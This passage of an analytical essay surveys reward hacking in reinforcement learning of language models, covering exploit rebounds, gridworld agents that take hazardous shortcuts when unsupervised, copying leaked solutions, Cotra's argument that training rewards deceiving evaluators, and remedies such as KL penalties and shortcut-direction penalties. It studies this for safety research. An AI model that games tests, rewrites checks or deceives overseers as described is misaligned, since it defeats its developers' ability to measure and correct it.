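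Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase may have taught the models what kind of output would pass. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, similarly argue that, before hacking becomes visible, training on a proxy reward teaches a model to assess whether its work is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it. But the rebound does not require such learning, since ordinary reinforcement could have made the successful form of the exploit common if it had a small probability from the start.

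The researchers tested whether scarce honest rewards caused the return to hacking. When they used easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never entered the third phase. Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, still entered it. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase for both models. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between easy and hard problems, because it changes how much the model learns from its honest successes without changing the problems or the exploit.

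A calculation shows why difficulty has this effect. Suppose a model nearly always tries to solve problems honestly and succeeds with probability s. The rewards then have a standard deviation of 3√(s(1 − s)), and a rare successful exploit beats the average by 3(1 − s). GRPO divides the second number by the first, which gives the exploit an advantage of

√((1 − s)/s).

The advantage of a rare exploit that earns full reward, divided by the standard deviation of rewards, is 3.0 when the model solves 10% of the problems honestly and 0.8 when it solves 60%. Training therefore reinforces the exploit less as honest success rises, but the exploit keeps some advantage as long as the model still fails some problems. Easier problems may delay hacking in some runs without preventing it.

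Prime Intellect found that a model could also learn an exploit faster when its task was very easy. In another experiment, the model received a hidden reward for using the word "silver" while following visible writing instructions. Half the outputs contained the word after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, after 47 when the model could already do it perfectly, and after 77 when the task was moderately difficult and the model was still improving. The hidden reward was added to the reward for the task, so using the word raised the total even for a perfect answer. But a coding exploit that only replaces a correct solution earns no such bonus, so its advantage shrinks to zero as the model approaches perfect performance.

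### Gridworlds and the height question

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. Some of these worlds have two scores, an observed reward that the agent could be trained on and a hidden reward that reflects what the designers want. In one, the shortest path to the goal crosses a hazard, and the observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present.

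Four large models played without training on these tasks. In the supervisor world, all of them tended to take the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 28.09 but a hidden reward of only 13.39. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards, so some of this behaviour may reflect misunderstanding rather than gaming. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, one model got a high hidden reward by accident, because it mistook the tile that could switch it off for an object to collect.

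In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps and earns observed reward by stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells and averaged an observed reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07. GPT-5-mini's loop therefore did worse than completing laps even in observed reward.

The researchers then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on everything and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward, so the gap came from training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. They argue that the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so the models never try the better alternatives. Assigning credit to individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore and adding a bonus for randomness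 did not solve the problem.

Their results include all three answers to the height question, however:

| World | Learned behaviour and its observed reward | Alternative | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Short path through the hazard; about 40 for the 14B model | Safe path, which earns less when nobody is watching | A |
| Boat Race | Stepping on and off one arrow tile; about 22 | Completing laps; about 24 | B or C |
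| Island Navigation | Entering the water, which ends the episode; a poor score | Reaching the goal; about 45 | C |

In the supervisor world, the 14B model's observed reward was close to the estimated maximum. Better exploration could have raised that reward only slightly, and the model would still have taken the short path when the supervisor was away. Insufficient exploration therefore cannot be the main reason for that gap.

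Boat Race is less clear, because the figure for completing laps comes from a much larger model than the others. The difference of about two points could mean that laps earn slightly more, or that both behaviours earn the same and the smaller models wasted a few moves. A tiny advantage seemed to be enough in CoinRun, but there the agent often reached the coin by accident. In Boat Race, the smaller models never sampled a policy that completed laps, so any advantage it had could not affect the updates. Each GRPO group contained only four attempts, which made a rare lap even less likely to appear.

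Island Navigation is the strongest evidence of a search failure, although its observed reward is exactly what the designers want. The models lose a point for each step. The smaller ones mistook water for the goal, and entering it ended the episode before they lost more points by wandering. One of the three 14B runs reached the real goal and scored about 45, so a much better policy was available under the same reward. As with the robot arm that held on to its brick, the mistake scored better than anything else the models usually tried.

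### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Some researchers deliberately make reward impossible to earn honestly. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions fails. An honest policy earns no reward from these tests, however skilled it becomes. This is the most extreme form of case A, because the intended behaviour has no peak in the reward landscape.

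In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 such problems. The prompt included hints about possible exploits, and each run lasted only 24 steps. By the end, the runs that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time, but other runs never learned to. A run whose sampled outputs all get the same reward has no gradient, so it can stay on a plateau even though no intended behaviour competes with the exploit.

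When the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking favourably, nearly every run began to hack after 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny think the documents made hacking easier to learn by supplying facts about the exploits and presenting them positively. The reward was the same, so the faster discovery must have come from a change in the starting policy.

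Impossible tests also make it easy to measure hacking after a model has trained on other tasks, since every pass is an exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with loopholes, then tests it on tasks that it can pass only by cheating. A high pass rate on such a test shows that a model will cheat when honest work cannot succeed, but not that it would prefer an exploit to a solution it could find.

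*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly but that also contained shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning increased the use of exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which fits the rebound result.

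### Exploits in laboratories' own training

Developers have found similar exploits in the training of their own models. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models earned reward by finding solutions left in their coding environments, for example in the project's history or in another copy of the code. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes agents that obtained the reference source code during training instead of working out a solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments.

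Copying a solution that was left behind differs from rewriting or disabling a test because the copied solution is usually correct. It would pass even a perfect set of tests, so stricter tests alone would not make honest work score higher. The designers object to how the model obtained the program, but a reward based only on the final code cannot measure this. Copying also works whenever a solution has been left behind, while honest repair sometimes fails, so copying scores higher on average.

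Xiaomi's report also contains evidence that training does not find every exploit. The developers used a separate agent to search for weaknesses in the prepared environments, and it found many exploits they had not observed during training. Some may have been too rare for the trained model to sample, and others may have appeared in outputs that nobody checked. Either way, gradient-based training will not necessarily find an exploit quickly, even if the exploit earns a high reward.

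*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used outputs from those models to train others, which spread the habit. This exploit is easy to find because a model can mention a goblin in almost any answer.

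Rogero also quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models during training, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2025. Models that could not complete a coding task openly considered ways to make the tests pass without doing the work. A 2025 study at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, found that learning to hack in coding environments could also lead a model to deceive people and sabotage safety research. According to Jose and Stastny, the model's prompt in that study included hints about the exploits, as in their own experiment. The Anthropic study is therefore better evidence about the effects of hacking than about how easily a model discovers an exploit unaided during training.

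The rates that Rogero gives for recent commercial models come from tests of finished models. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems and judged that in 63% of the successful ones the model had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. Exploits can therefore be common in finished models, but these tests don't show when during training the models learned them, or whether honest solving was the more common behaviour earlier in training.

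## Whether training can leave a proxy behaviour

Training does not always stay at the behaviour it reaches first. The mouse that learned to go to the corner later learned to go to the cheese, and coding models that had been solving problems honestly later switched to exploits. Where training does stay, the policy may have stopped producing the alternatives, so it gets no data about them. The behaviours between the current one and an alternative may also score worse than both. Or the alternative may score no higher on the training data, so nothing pushes the policy towards it.

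### A policy that makes its own data

In supervised learning, the dataset doesn't depend on what the network does, so if the network relies on a cue that is wrong for some examples, those examples still appear in every pass through the data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is trained only on what it samples, so learning a proxy changes its later data. As the proxy behaviour becomes more common, the policy samples alternatives less often.

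Whether a better behaviour disappears for good depends on how fast its probability falls. Suppose each training step samples 256 outputs, and the better behaviour starts with a probability of one in 1,000. If that probability halves every two steps, then even if training continues forever, the policy will produce the behaviour only about 0.9 times on average, and there is a 42% chance that it never will. If the probability instead falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, the expected count grows without limit, but it reaches only about 3.7 in the first million steps. The guarantee that exact policy gradient eventually leaves a softmax plateau therefore does not automatically extend to training from samples.

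Some algorithms reuse old data. A deep Q-network, for example, learns to estimate future reward from a store of past experience. Reusing data can preserve information about an alternative behaviour for a while, but only if an earlier version of the policy tried it.

In online debates, some people have suggested that a sophisticated agent could cause this kind of lock-in on purpose. Suppose training has given an agent a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and a maze now leads to a blueberry worth 100. An agent that wants raspberries, and expects the blueberry to change what it wants, could stay out of the maze. Training would then never reinforce eating blueberries. Critics reply that an agent able to predict the effect of the update could also predict the reward of 100, and that existing planning algorithms would send it into the maze. The suggestion therefore requires an agent that already cares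 about something other than reward and explores accordingly.

### A reward behind 300 exact actions

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against the idea that, because training selects for reward, a trained policy must get as much reward as it can. In an extreme example of a reward that a policy never discovers, he imagines that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, could trigger a glitch worth a million points by performing 300 precise actions in a row. Triggering the glitch would be by far the best policy under the training reward, but a policy that chose at random among ten actions would complete the sequence once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. A policy that got each action right 90% of the time would complete it about once in 50 trillion attempts, and one that got each action right 99% of the time would complete it about once in 20.

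One reply is that this difficulty comes from exploration, not from gradient descent itself. Supervised training on a recording of the 300 actions would avoid it, because each action would get its own correction, however unlikely the whole sequence was.

However, policy gradient would have difficulty with the glitch even if it could compute the gradient exactly. At odds of one in 10³⁰⁰, a million points add only 10⁻²⁹⁴ to the average reward, so the expected reward is nearly flat around the random policy. For policy gradient, a behaviour that is hard to find by exploration is therefore also hard to reach by following the exact gradient.

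We also learn little from the example about reward flaws that are easy to find. If evaluators rate flattering answers slightly higher on most tasks, a policy will sample such answers during ordinary training.

### An argument that training favours manipulation

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a highly capable model, Alex, largely on human ratings of its work. Her argument has four steps:

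1. Alex understands that it is a model in training, and knows a good deal about what its evaluators believe and like.
2. The evaluators make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes earns a higher rating than an honest one.
3. A strategy of seeking the best rating, by honest means or not, therefore earns more overall than honesty does. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".
4. Gradient descent finds the strategy that earns more.

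To illustrate the second step, she imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get a better rating by hiding the fact. More careful evaluators and penalties for observed misconduct would change which deceptions improve Alex's ratings. But honesty could at best earn the same ratings as the other strategy, and only if no deception anywhere in training still improved them.

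On this argument, manipulation is an example of case A, since the proxy gets more reward than the intended behaviour. It would then be good if training got stuck at the intended behaviour, as a local optimum with lower reward. Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to count on this, because gradient descent would have to be powerful enough to produce a model like Alex, yet repeatedly fail to find an obvious strategy that gets more reward.

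In the comments on Cotra's post, Turner disputed the fourth step. He argued that a model would not choose actions for their reward unless it already wanted reward, and pointed out that neuroscientists who know about rewarding brain stimulation do not wire up their own brains. Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour, and that models with many different motives could play the training game.

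### The incompetent manipulator

Cotra had said that stronger arguments for gradient descent favouring benign behaviour might change her mind. A commenter on the post, apparently Ivan Vendrov, offered one. Gradient descent changes a model a little at a time, and the commenter assumes that a model's capabilities also change continuously with its parameters. A skilled manipulator must therefore develop from an unskilled one, perhaps one that can fool careless supervisors but not careful ones. Trainers could penalise unskilled manipulation by setting traps, searching for situations that tempt the model to deceive, and bringing in careful supervisors at random. If the unskilled manipulator scores lower than a model that does not try to manipulate, gradient descent will not move towards it and will never reach the skilled one.

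The comment compares the incompetent manipulator with a random model, but a random model does most tasks very badly, so the manipulator could easily outscore it. The relevant question is whether a policy that manipulates a little more would score worse than the current one.

Adam Jermyn objected that continuity offers little reassurance if a capability can rise very steeply, and that models with memory can learn a lot between gradient steps. Vendrov agreed that he would not rely entirely on the assumption, but said he would be very surprised if a single step produced a large jump.

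A commenter who posts as dsj distinguished between having a capability and using it, and described a model that seeks reward and learns to plan, understand people and persuade them through harmless tasks. The model sometimes considers deceiving its supervisors but correctly judges that it would probably fail. Later, when its skills are good enough, it succeeds on its first serious attempt, so trainers never see clumsy deception that they could punish.

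In a reply to a different commenter, Cotra says she expects that a model could score a little higher on almost every complex task by being slightly less than forthright, for example by playing down a minor flaw in its work. If small deceptions raise the score even of an unskilled model, there may be no valley before those deceptions, although there could still be one before more serious deception. In the *Appendices* to the post, she adds that a successful exploit would immediately reinforce whatever led Alex to try it, and that a later penalty might not undo this.

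### Skill and willingness

A small model of the argument shows when penalties work. Suppose that a policy attempts manipulation with probability a and otherwise behaves honestly, which earns h. An attempt succeeds with probability s and earns 1. If it fails, it costs a penalty of c. The expected reward is

J = (1 − a)h + a(s − c(1 − s)).

More frequent attempts raise J only if

s > (h + c)/(1 + c).

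With h = 0.7 and a penalty of 1, attempts are worthwhile only when they succeed more than 85% of the time. This threshold alone supports the valley argument, but the slope of J with respect to s is a(1 + c), so greater skill increases J whenever the policy makes any attempts. The penalty makes this increase larger, because a more skilled manipulator avoids more penalties.

If separate logits control a and s, gradient ascent can therefore go around the valley. It first makes attempts rare while slowly improving the few that remain, then makes attempts common again once they succeed often enough. The table shows what happens with exact gradients when a starts at 10% and s at 20%. As before, one unit of time corresponds to one step with a learning rate of 1.

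| Penalty for failure | Success rate at which attempts pay | Lowest rate of attempts | Time until half of outputs are attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1 in 130 | About 1,750 units |
| 1 | 85% | 1 in 820 | About 8,900 units |
| 10 | 97% | 1 in 16,000 | About 150,000 units |

In this model, penalties delay manipulation but never prevent it. The delay may be long enough in practice, especially as an algorithm that works from samples would rarely sample an attempt at manipulation.

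The result changes if a single parameter x sets both probabilities, so that a policy can become more skilled only by trying more often. With a penalty of 1, the expected reward is then 0.7 − 1.7x + 2x², which is lowest at x = 0.425. A policy that starts below this point stops manipulating entirely, and longer training does not reverse this. The valley argument therefore requires both that incompetent manipulators score poorly and that skill and willingness are so closely linked that training cannot raise one without the other.

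General competence is the most obvious thing that could break this link. A model can learn to persuade from tasks in which persuasion is harmless, or from pretraining text. If its success rate starts at 90%, a penalty of 1 is too small to make attempts unprofitable, so they increase from the first step. The timing of the penalty therefore matters, and one suggestion in online discussions is to punish deception heavily while a model is still bad at it. But fine-tuning usually comes after pretraining, by which time a language model may already be able to tell an obvious lie from a subtle one. Penalising the lies that supervisors notice might then teach it to prefer lies they miss.

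Wu and Tang's LeetCode experiment is close to a test of the valley argument, although failed exploits carried no special penalty. The models gave up their failing exploits, but successful ones began to take over only about 15 steps later, so the low scores of incompetent attempts did not protect honest solving for long.

### Valleys protect whatever is already there

The calculation is the same whichever behaviour the designers want. Suppose a policy has learned an exploit that reliably earns 0.7, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Honest attempts earn more on average only if they succeed more than 70% of the time. An extra penalty of 1 for failed attempts raises that threshold to 85%. The valley in expected reward that keeps an honest policy from learning to manipulate would also keep an exploiting policy from learning to solve problems.

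The robot arm that held on to its brick was in this position. In the motorway simulation, a valley may instead have kept the small networks merging as the designers intended.

A penalty for clumsy manipulation helps most if training has already produced a policy that behaves well. It has little effect on a policy that has already learned to manipulate people competently, because such a policy seldom fails. Penalties for honest mistakes could even make things worse by discouraging a policy from attempting problems it might learn to solve.

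### A cue that stays after its reason has gone

Cotra has described evidence that would make her more optimistic. In the *Appendices*, she asks for repeated, correct predictions of how gradient descent will fall short. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. In the comments, she describes testing whether a motive persists by training a model to pursue red things, then rewarding it for pursuing blue ones and checking whether it still pursues red ones.

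In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues ran an experiment on image classifiers that resembles the second test but is less demanding. They added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to some of the photographs in CIFAR-10, with the box's position indicating the class. A standard image network learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning when 60% of the original training images had contained a box, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

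| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could classify photographs that had no box fairly well. But when a box was present, the network usually based its classification on the box instead of the photograph.

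This proxy survives further training, but that does not show that training was trapped. The fine-tuning images contained no boxes, so a network that would follow a box and a network that ignored boxes could get the same score on them, as in case B. Cotra's test would be harder to pass because it would reward the model for abandoning what it had learned.

### Paths between networks that use different cues

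Lubana and colleagues also examined whether a barrier separates networks that rely on different cues. They measured performance at points along paths between the parameters of a network trained with boxes and those of a network trained without them. A path has a barrier if the loss somewhere on it rises above the weighted average of the losses at its ends.

They found barriers on the straight lines between these networks, even after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, which does not affect what the network computes. But they easily found gently curved paths without a barrier. They also showed that, with enough parameters, a continuous path without a barrier must exist between any two such solutions. Scimeca and colleagues had similarly found curved paths between colour networks and orientation networks.

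Juneja and colleagues (2022, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*) found large barriers on the straight lines between some text classifiers trained similarly on the same data. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the networks fell into clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. On specially designed test sentences, one cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, and another relied on simple rules about syntax. Ordinary differences between training runs can therefore determine which strategy a network learns.

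Lubana and colleagues conjecture that, after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the hidden units, two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. The earlier network with two weights shows why the allowance for symmetries matters. The settings a = 0.1, b = 10 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function with zero loss, but halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 5.05, the output is about 25.5 instead of 1, and the loss is about 300. The curve ab = 1 also joins the two settings, and the loss stays at zero along it.

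Training can therefore sometimes get from one solution to another even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Gradient descent can take a curved route, and large steps may carry it over a barrier. In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 passes through data without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed on the same side of the barrier and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, they ended up on the other side and no longer relied on the box. The exception was a network whose original training images had all contained boxes, which changed even with a small learning rate because it had learned nothing about the photographs that it could use without the boxes.

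Even if a path has no barrier, training may not follow it. The researchers found their curved paths by fixing both ends and adjusting the curve between them, whereas gradient descent has no information about the far end.

The connectivity-based method in the table moves a network to the far side of a barrier. It also trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly with and without a box. Both parts proved important in tests that removed one at a time. However, the method used images with boxes as well as clean ones, which gave it information that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. Its success shows that a better solution was available, but not that a barrier had prevented ordinary fine-tuning from reaching it.

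Both studies used fixed datasets, so the training examples were the same at every point on a path. A policy that samples its own data may not generate the examples it needs to leave a proxy behaviour. Even if the reward never fell along the path from the proxy to the intended behaviour, it might start to rise only where the policy produced outputs that it almost never samples at the start.

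## What interventions show about the cause

Most remedies for reward hacking change one thing about training, such as the reward, the starting probabilities or the range of outputs that the policy tries, so their results are evidence about the cause. If the reward is the cause, a remedy should work when it makes the exploit score lower than the intended solution. If training is failing to find a higher-scoring solution, wider search should help even when the reward stays the same.

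Some remedies also add information about which outputs are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why this matters when training uses an automatic checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Suppose the checker accepts two answers to a problem, A and B, only one of which is right. Training proceeds identically whichever one is right, because the rewards are the same. An adjustment that makes only B rarer reduces errors if B is wrong, but reduces correct answers if B is right. Moya and colleagues prove that no method based only on the records of such training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

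Such a method can still succeed on particular tasks, as gradient regularization did, but only if the hacks on those tasks differ from correct answers in some way that the method exploits, such as being rare at first or having sharp rewards. A remedy that adds information about correctness could succeed whatever the shape of the landscape.

| Remedy | What it changes | Adds information about correctness? |
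|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far the policy can move from its start | No |
| Trusted directions | Which way the parameters can move | Yes, from clean examples |
| Shortcut penalty | The reward for suspected hacks | Yes, from labelled sentences |
| Gradient fingerprints | Which outputs the model trains on | Yes, from labelled groups of outputs |
| Exploration bonus | Which outputs the policy tries | No |

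### Staying close to the starting policy

To keep the policy near a reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, a KL penalty changes the training objective from J to J − βK, where β is the strength of the penalty and

K = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

averaged over prompts. The usual reason for the penalty is a fault in the reward. As Ackermann and colleagues explain, developers train a reward model on outputs from the initial policy, so its scores are most reliable for similar outputs.

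The ideal penalised policy weights outputs by exp(R/β), so with β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two outputs by about 22,000. With that advantage, a behaviour that starts at a probability of one in 1,000 ends at about 96%, but one that starts at one in a million ends at about 2%. The penalty therefore holds back an improbable intended behaviour as much as an improbable exploit.

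In the 901-output example, the best output starts out 100 times rarer than the mediocre one, and its reward is 0.2 higher. If β is above about 0.043, even a perfect optimiser of the penalised score would produce the mediocre output more often than the best one, so the penalty has turned case C into something like case A.

Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how much hacking can change when rewards are 0 or 1 and training follows exact gradients from the reference policy. If the checker accepts a fraction p₀ of outputs at the start, K is at most (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of a hack changes by at most √(K/2). For a model that initially passes half the time, this limit is below 1 only if β is above 0.25. The LeetCode rebound runs and the leaked-answer runs both used 0.001, and the gridworld runs used 0.01. GRPO rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough, but the exploits in those runs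 appeared under only a very weak penalty.

The penalty limits how much behaviour can change in any direction. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, in which a policy that has become more accurate than its reference drifts back towards the reference's errors.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when outputs either pass or fail, a very weak penalty (small β) tends to push the model towards a single accepted output. The model may be unable to represent all the acceptable answers in their original proportions, but it can easily learn to repeat one. If the checker has a loophole, that answer could be one that exploits it.

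Ackermann and colleagues found that the KL penalty helped when a learned reward model or a language model judge supplied the score, but not when a fixed rule checked school mathematics. They note that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. This pattern fits the explanation that the reward was faulty and the exploits were improbable at the start of training. It is harder to reconcile with the explanation that the intended behaviour scores highly but was itself improbable at the start, because the penalty should then have made the results worse.

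### Keeping updates in trusted directions

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model. In their experiment with leaked mathematics answers, Deng and colleagues instead limited the direction of that movement. They first compared a run that learned to copy the answers with a clean run that did not. Training changes a model's weight matrices, and the change to each matrix can be split into components of decreasing size, each with its own direction in the layer's output. The researchers measured how closely the largest component's direction at step 20 matched its direction at step 80, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

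The average similarity was about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1. Deng and colleagues conclude that hacking arises when training drifts away from the model's natural direction of learning. But a model that switches from solving problems to copying answers has to change in a new way, so its updates would probably rotate whatever caused the switch. The comparison does not include a model that switches from one honest method to another.

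Their remedy begins with a short period of supervised training on clean examples. They keep the K largest output directions of the resulting change, and during reinforcement learning they replace each gradient G with

UΛUᵀG,

where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ weights them by their relative size. This discards every part of the gradient that lies outside those directions.

With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it did not reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten, hacking began after about 200 steps. After two passes through the data, true reward was between 0.510 and 0.529 for all three trusted-direction versions, compared with zero for ordinary training. The paper's batch settings imply that two passes take about 190 steps, so the scores for five and ten directions were probably measured just before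 hacking began.

The result shows that a model can be kept from copying answers without losing its honest performance. It does not show that ordinary training had missed a higher peak, since copying was an example of case A. The clean examples also gave the method information about correct behaviour, so its success is equally consistent with a simple fault in the reward. The model was small, and the researchers knew the loophole in advance. A comparison with the same number of random directions would help show whether the choice of directions mattered or only the restriction.

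Moya and colleagues propose a related method that audits a sample of accepted outputs to see whether they are correct. They use the results to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes errors more common. They then remove the component of that direction along the reward gradient and move the parameters against what remains. To a first approximation, the proxy reward rises as fast as before while probability shifts from errors to correct answers. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the checker's reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall. The method requires the error and reward directions to differ, but it makes no assumption about which behaviour is broader.

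### Penalising a representation of shortcuts

Wu and Tang tried to stop the rebound in their LeetCode experiment by looking for signs of hacking inside the model. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. One pair contrasts a proposal to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, with a proposal to fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activations for the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction.

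They then scored each output by how far its activations pointed in the shortcut direction. This score separated hacks from other outputs with an AUC of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less well.

The remedy, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of outputs with above-average shortcut scores. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an output's score exceeds the average for its prompt. When z is positive, the reward r becomes either

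- r − αz in the additive version, or
- r(1 − ασ(z)) in the multiplicative version, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The main experiments used α = 2. A successful exploit earns 3.5, so at z = 1 the additive version leaves it with 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. The multiplicative version gives it about −1.6. Because σ(z) is above one half whenever z is positive, the multiplicative version with α = 2 removes at least all the reward from every output with an above-average score, whereas α = 1 leaves some of it. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, while larger values changed little.

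The table compares the remedies after 200 training steps. The researchers measured hacking with the tests open to rewriting and honest success with the tests protected.

| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama 3.2 3B | Honest success, Phi-4-mini | Honest success, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed during sampling | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
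| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Additive shortcut penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 6.8% |

Removing the shortcut direction during sampling was the least effective remedy. It changes which outputs the model produces but not the reward each output receives. The two most effective remedies both reduced the reward for exploits, as we would expect if the fault lay in the reward. Once exploits received little reward, the models also recovered most of their honest performance, so on these problems the honest optimum was not too narrow for training to reach.

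The multiplicative penalty also reduced hacking in Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% with 4 billion parameters and from 75.2% to 16.0% with 8 billion. All these models are small, and the researchers had planted the loophole themselves. They also chose α using Phi-4-mini, so the results for that model may slightly overstate the penalty's effect.

### Telling hacks apart by their gradients

If honest solving and hacking change a model in different directions, the gradient for a single output may show which one produced it. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. For each output, their method computes the gradient that would make the output more likely, using small adapters in five layers. It then compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales it to length 1 to produce a "fingerprint". A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups,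 and a strong language model inspects 16 outputs from each group to identify which group contains the hacks.

A detection method's F1 score is high only if the method finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. On multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn reward by guessing, the fingerprints had an F1 score of about 80%. A method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it already has the answer scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40%. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, the fingerprints scored 77% at step 5 but only 16% at step 20. By then more than 90% of outputs were hacks, and the algorithm could no longer divide the outputs into one honest group and one hacking group.

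The length of the gradient did not distinguish hacks from honest outputs. At step 5 of the mathematics run, it averaged 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest outputs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that hacks are sharper, because the gradient of an output's probability is not the slope of its reward.

Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to reduce hacking. They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled outputs from the model, and discarded those that didn't earn the reward or were suspected hacks. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows the share of problems the model solved without relying on the leaked answer.

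| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering by shortened reasoning | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |

The fingerprints removed many of the outputs that the faulty reward had wrongly accepted, and correcting a reward should improve results. The improvement therefore provides no evidence about whether honest solving is a narrow peak.

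The random selection is more informative about the path of training. It used no information about correctness, yet on mathematics it avoided the collapse that came with continued reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the model no longer trained on its own latest outputs. Moya and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a growing share can speed up its own growth. In a tabular policy with one correct output and one exploit that both earn 1, the log of the exploit's odds against the correct output changes at the rate

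(1 − J)(π(exploit) − π(correct)).

The more common output becomes even more common, even though both receive the same reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed selection breaks this feedback loop. But it may also have changed the model less, and on code, the model fine-tuned on the random selection ended below its starting point.

### Searching more widely

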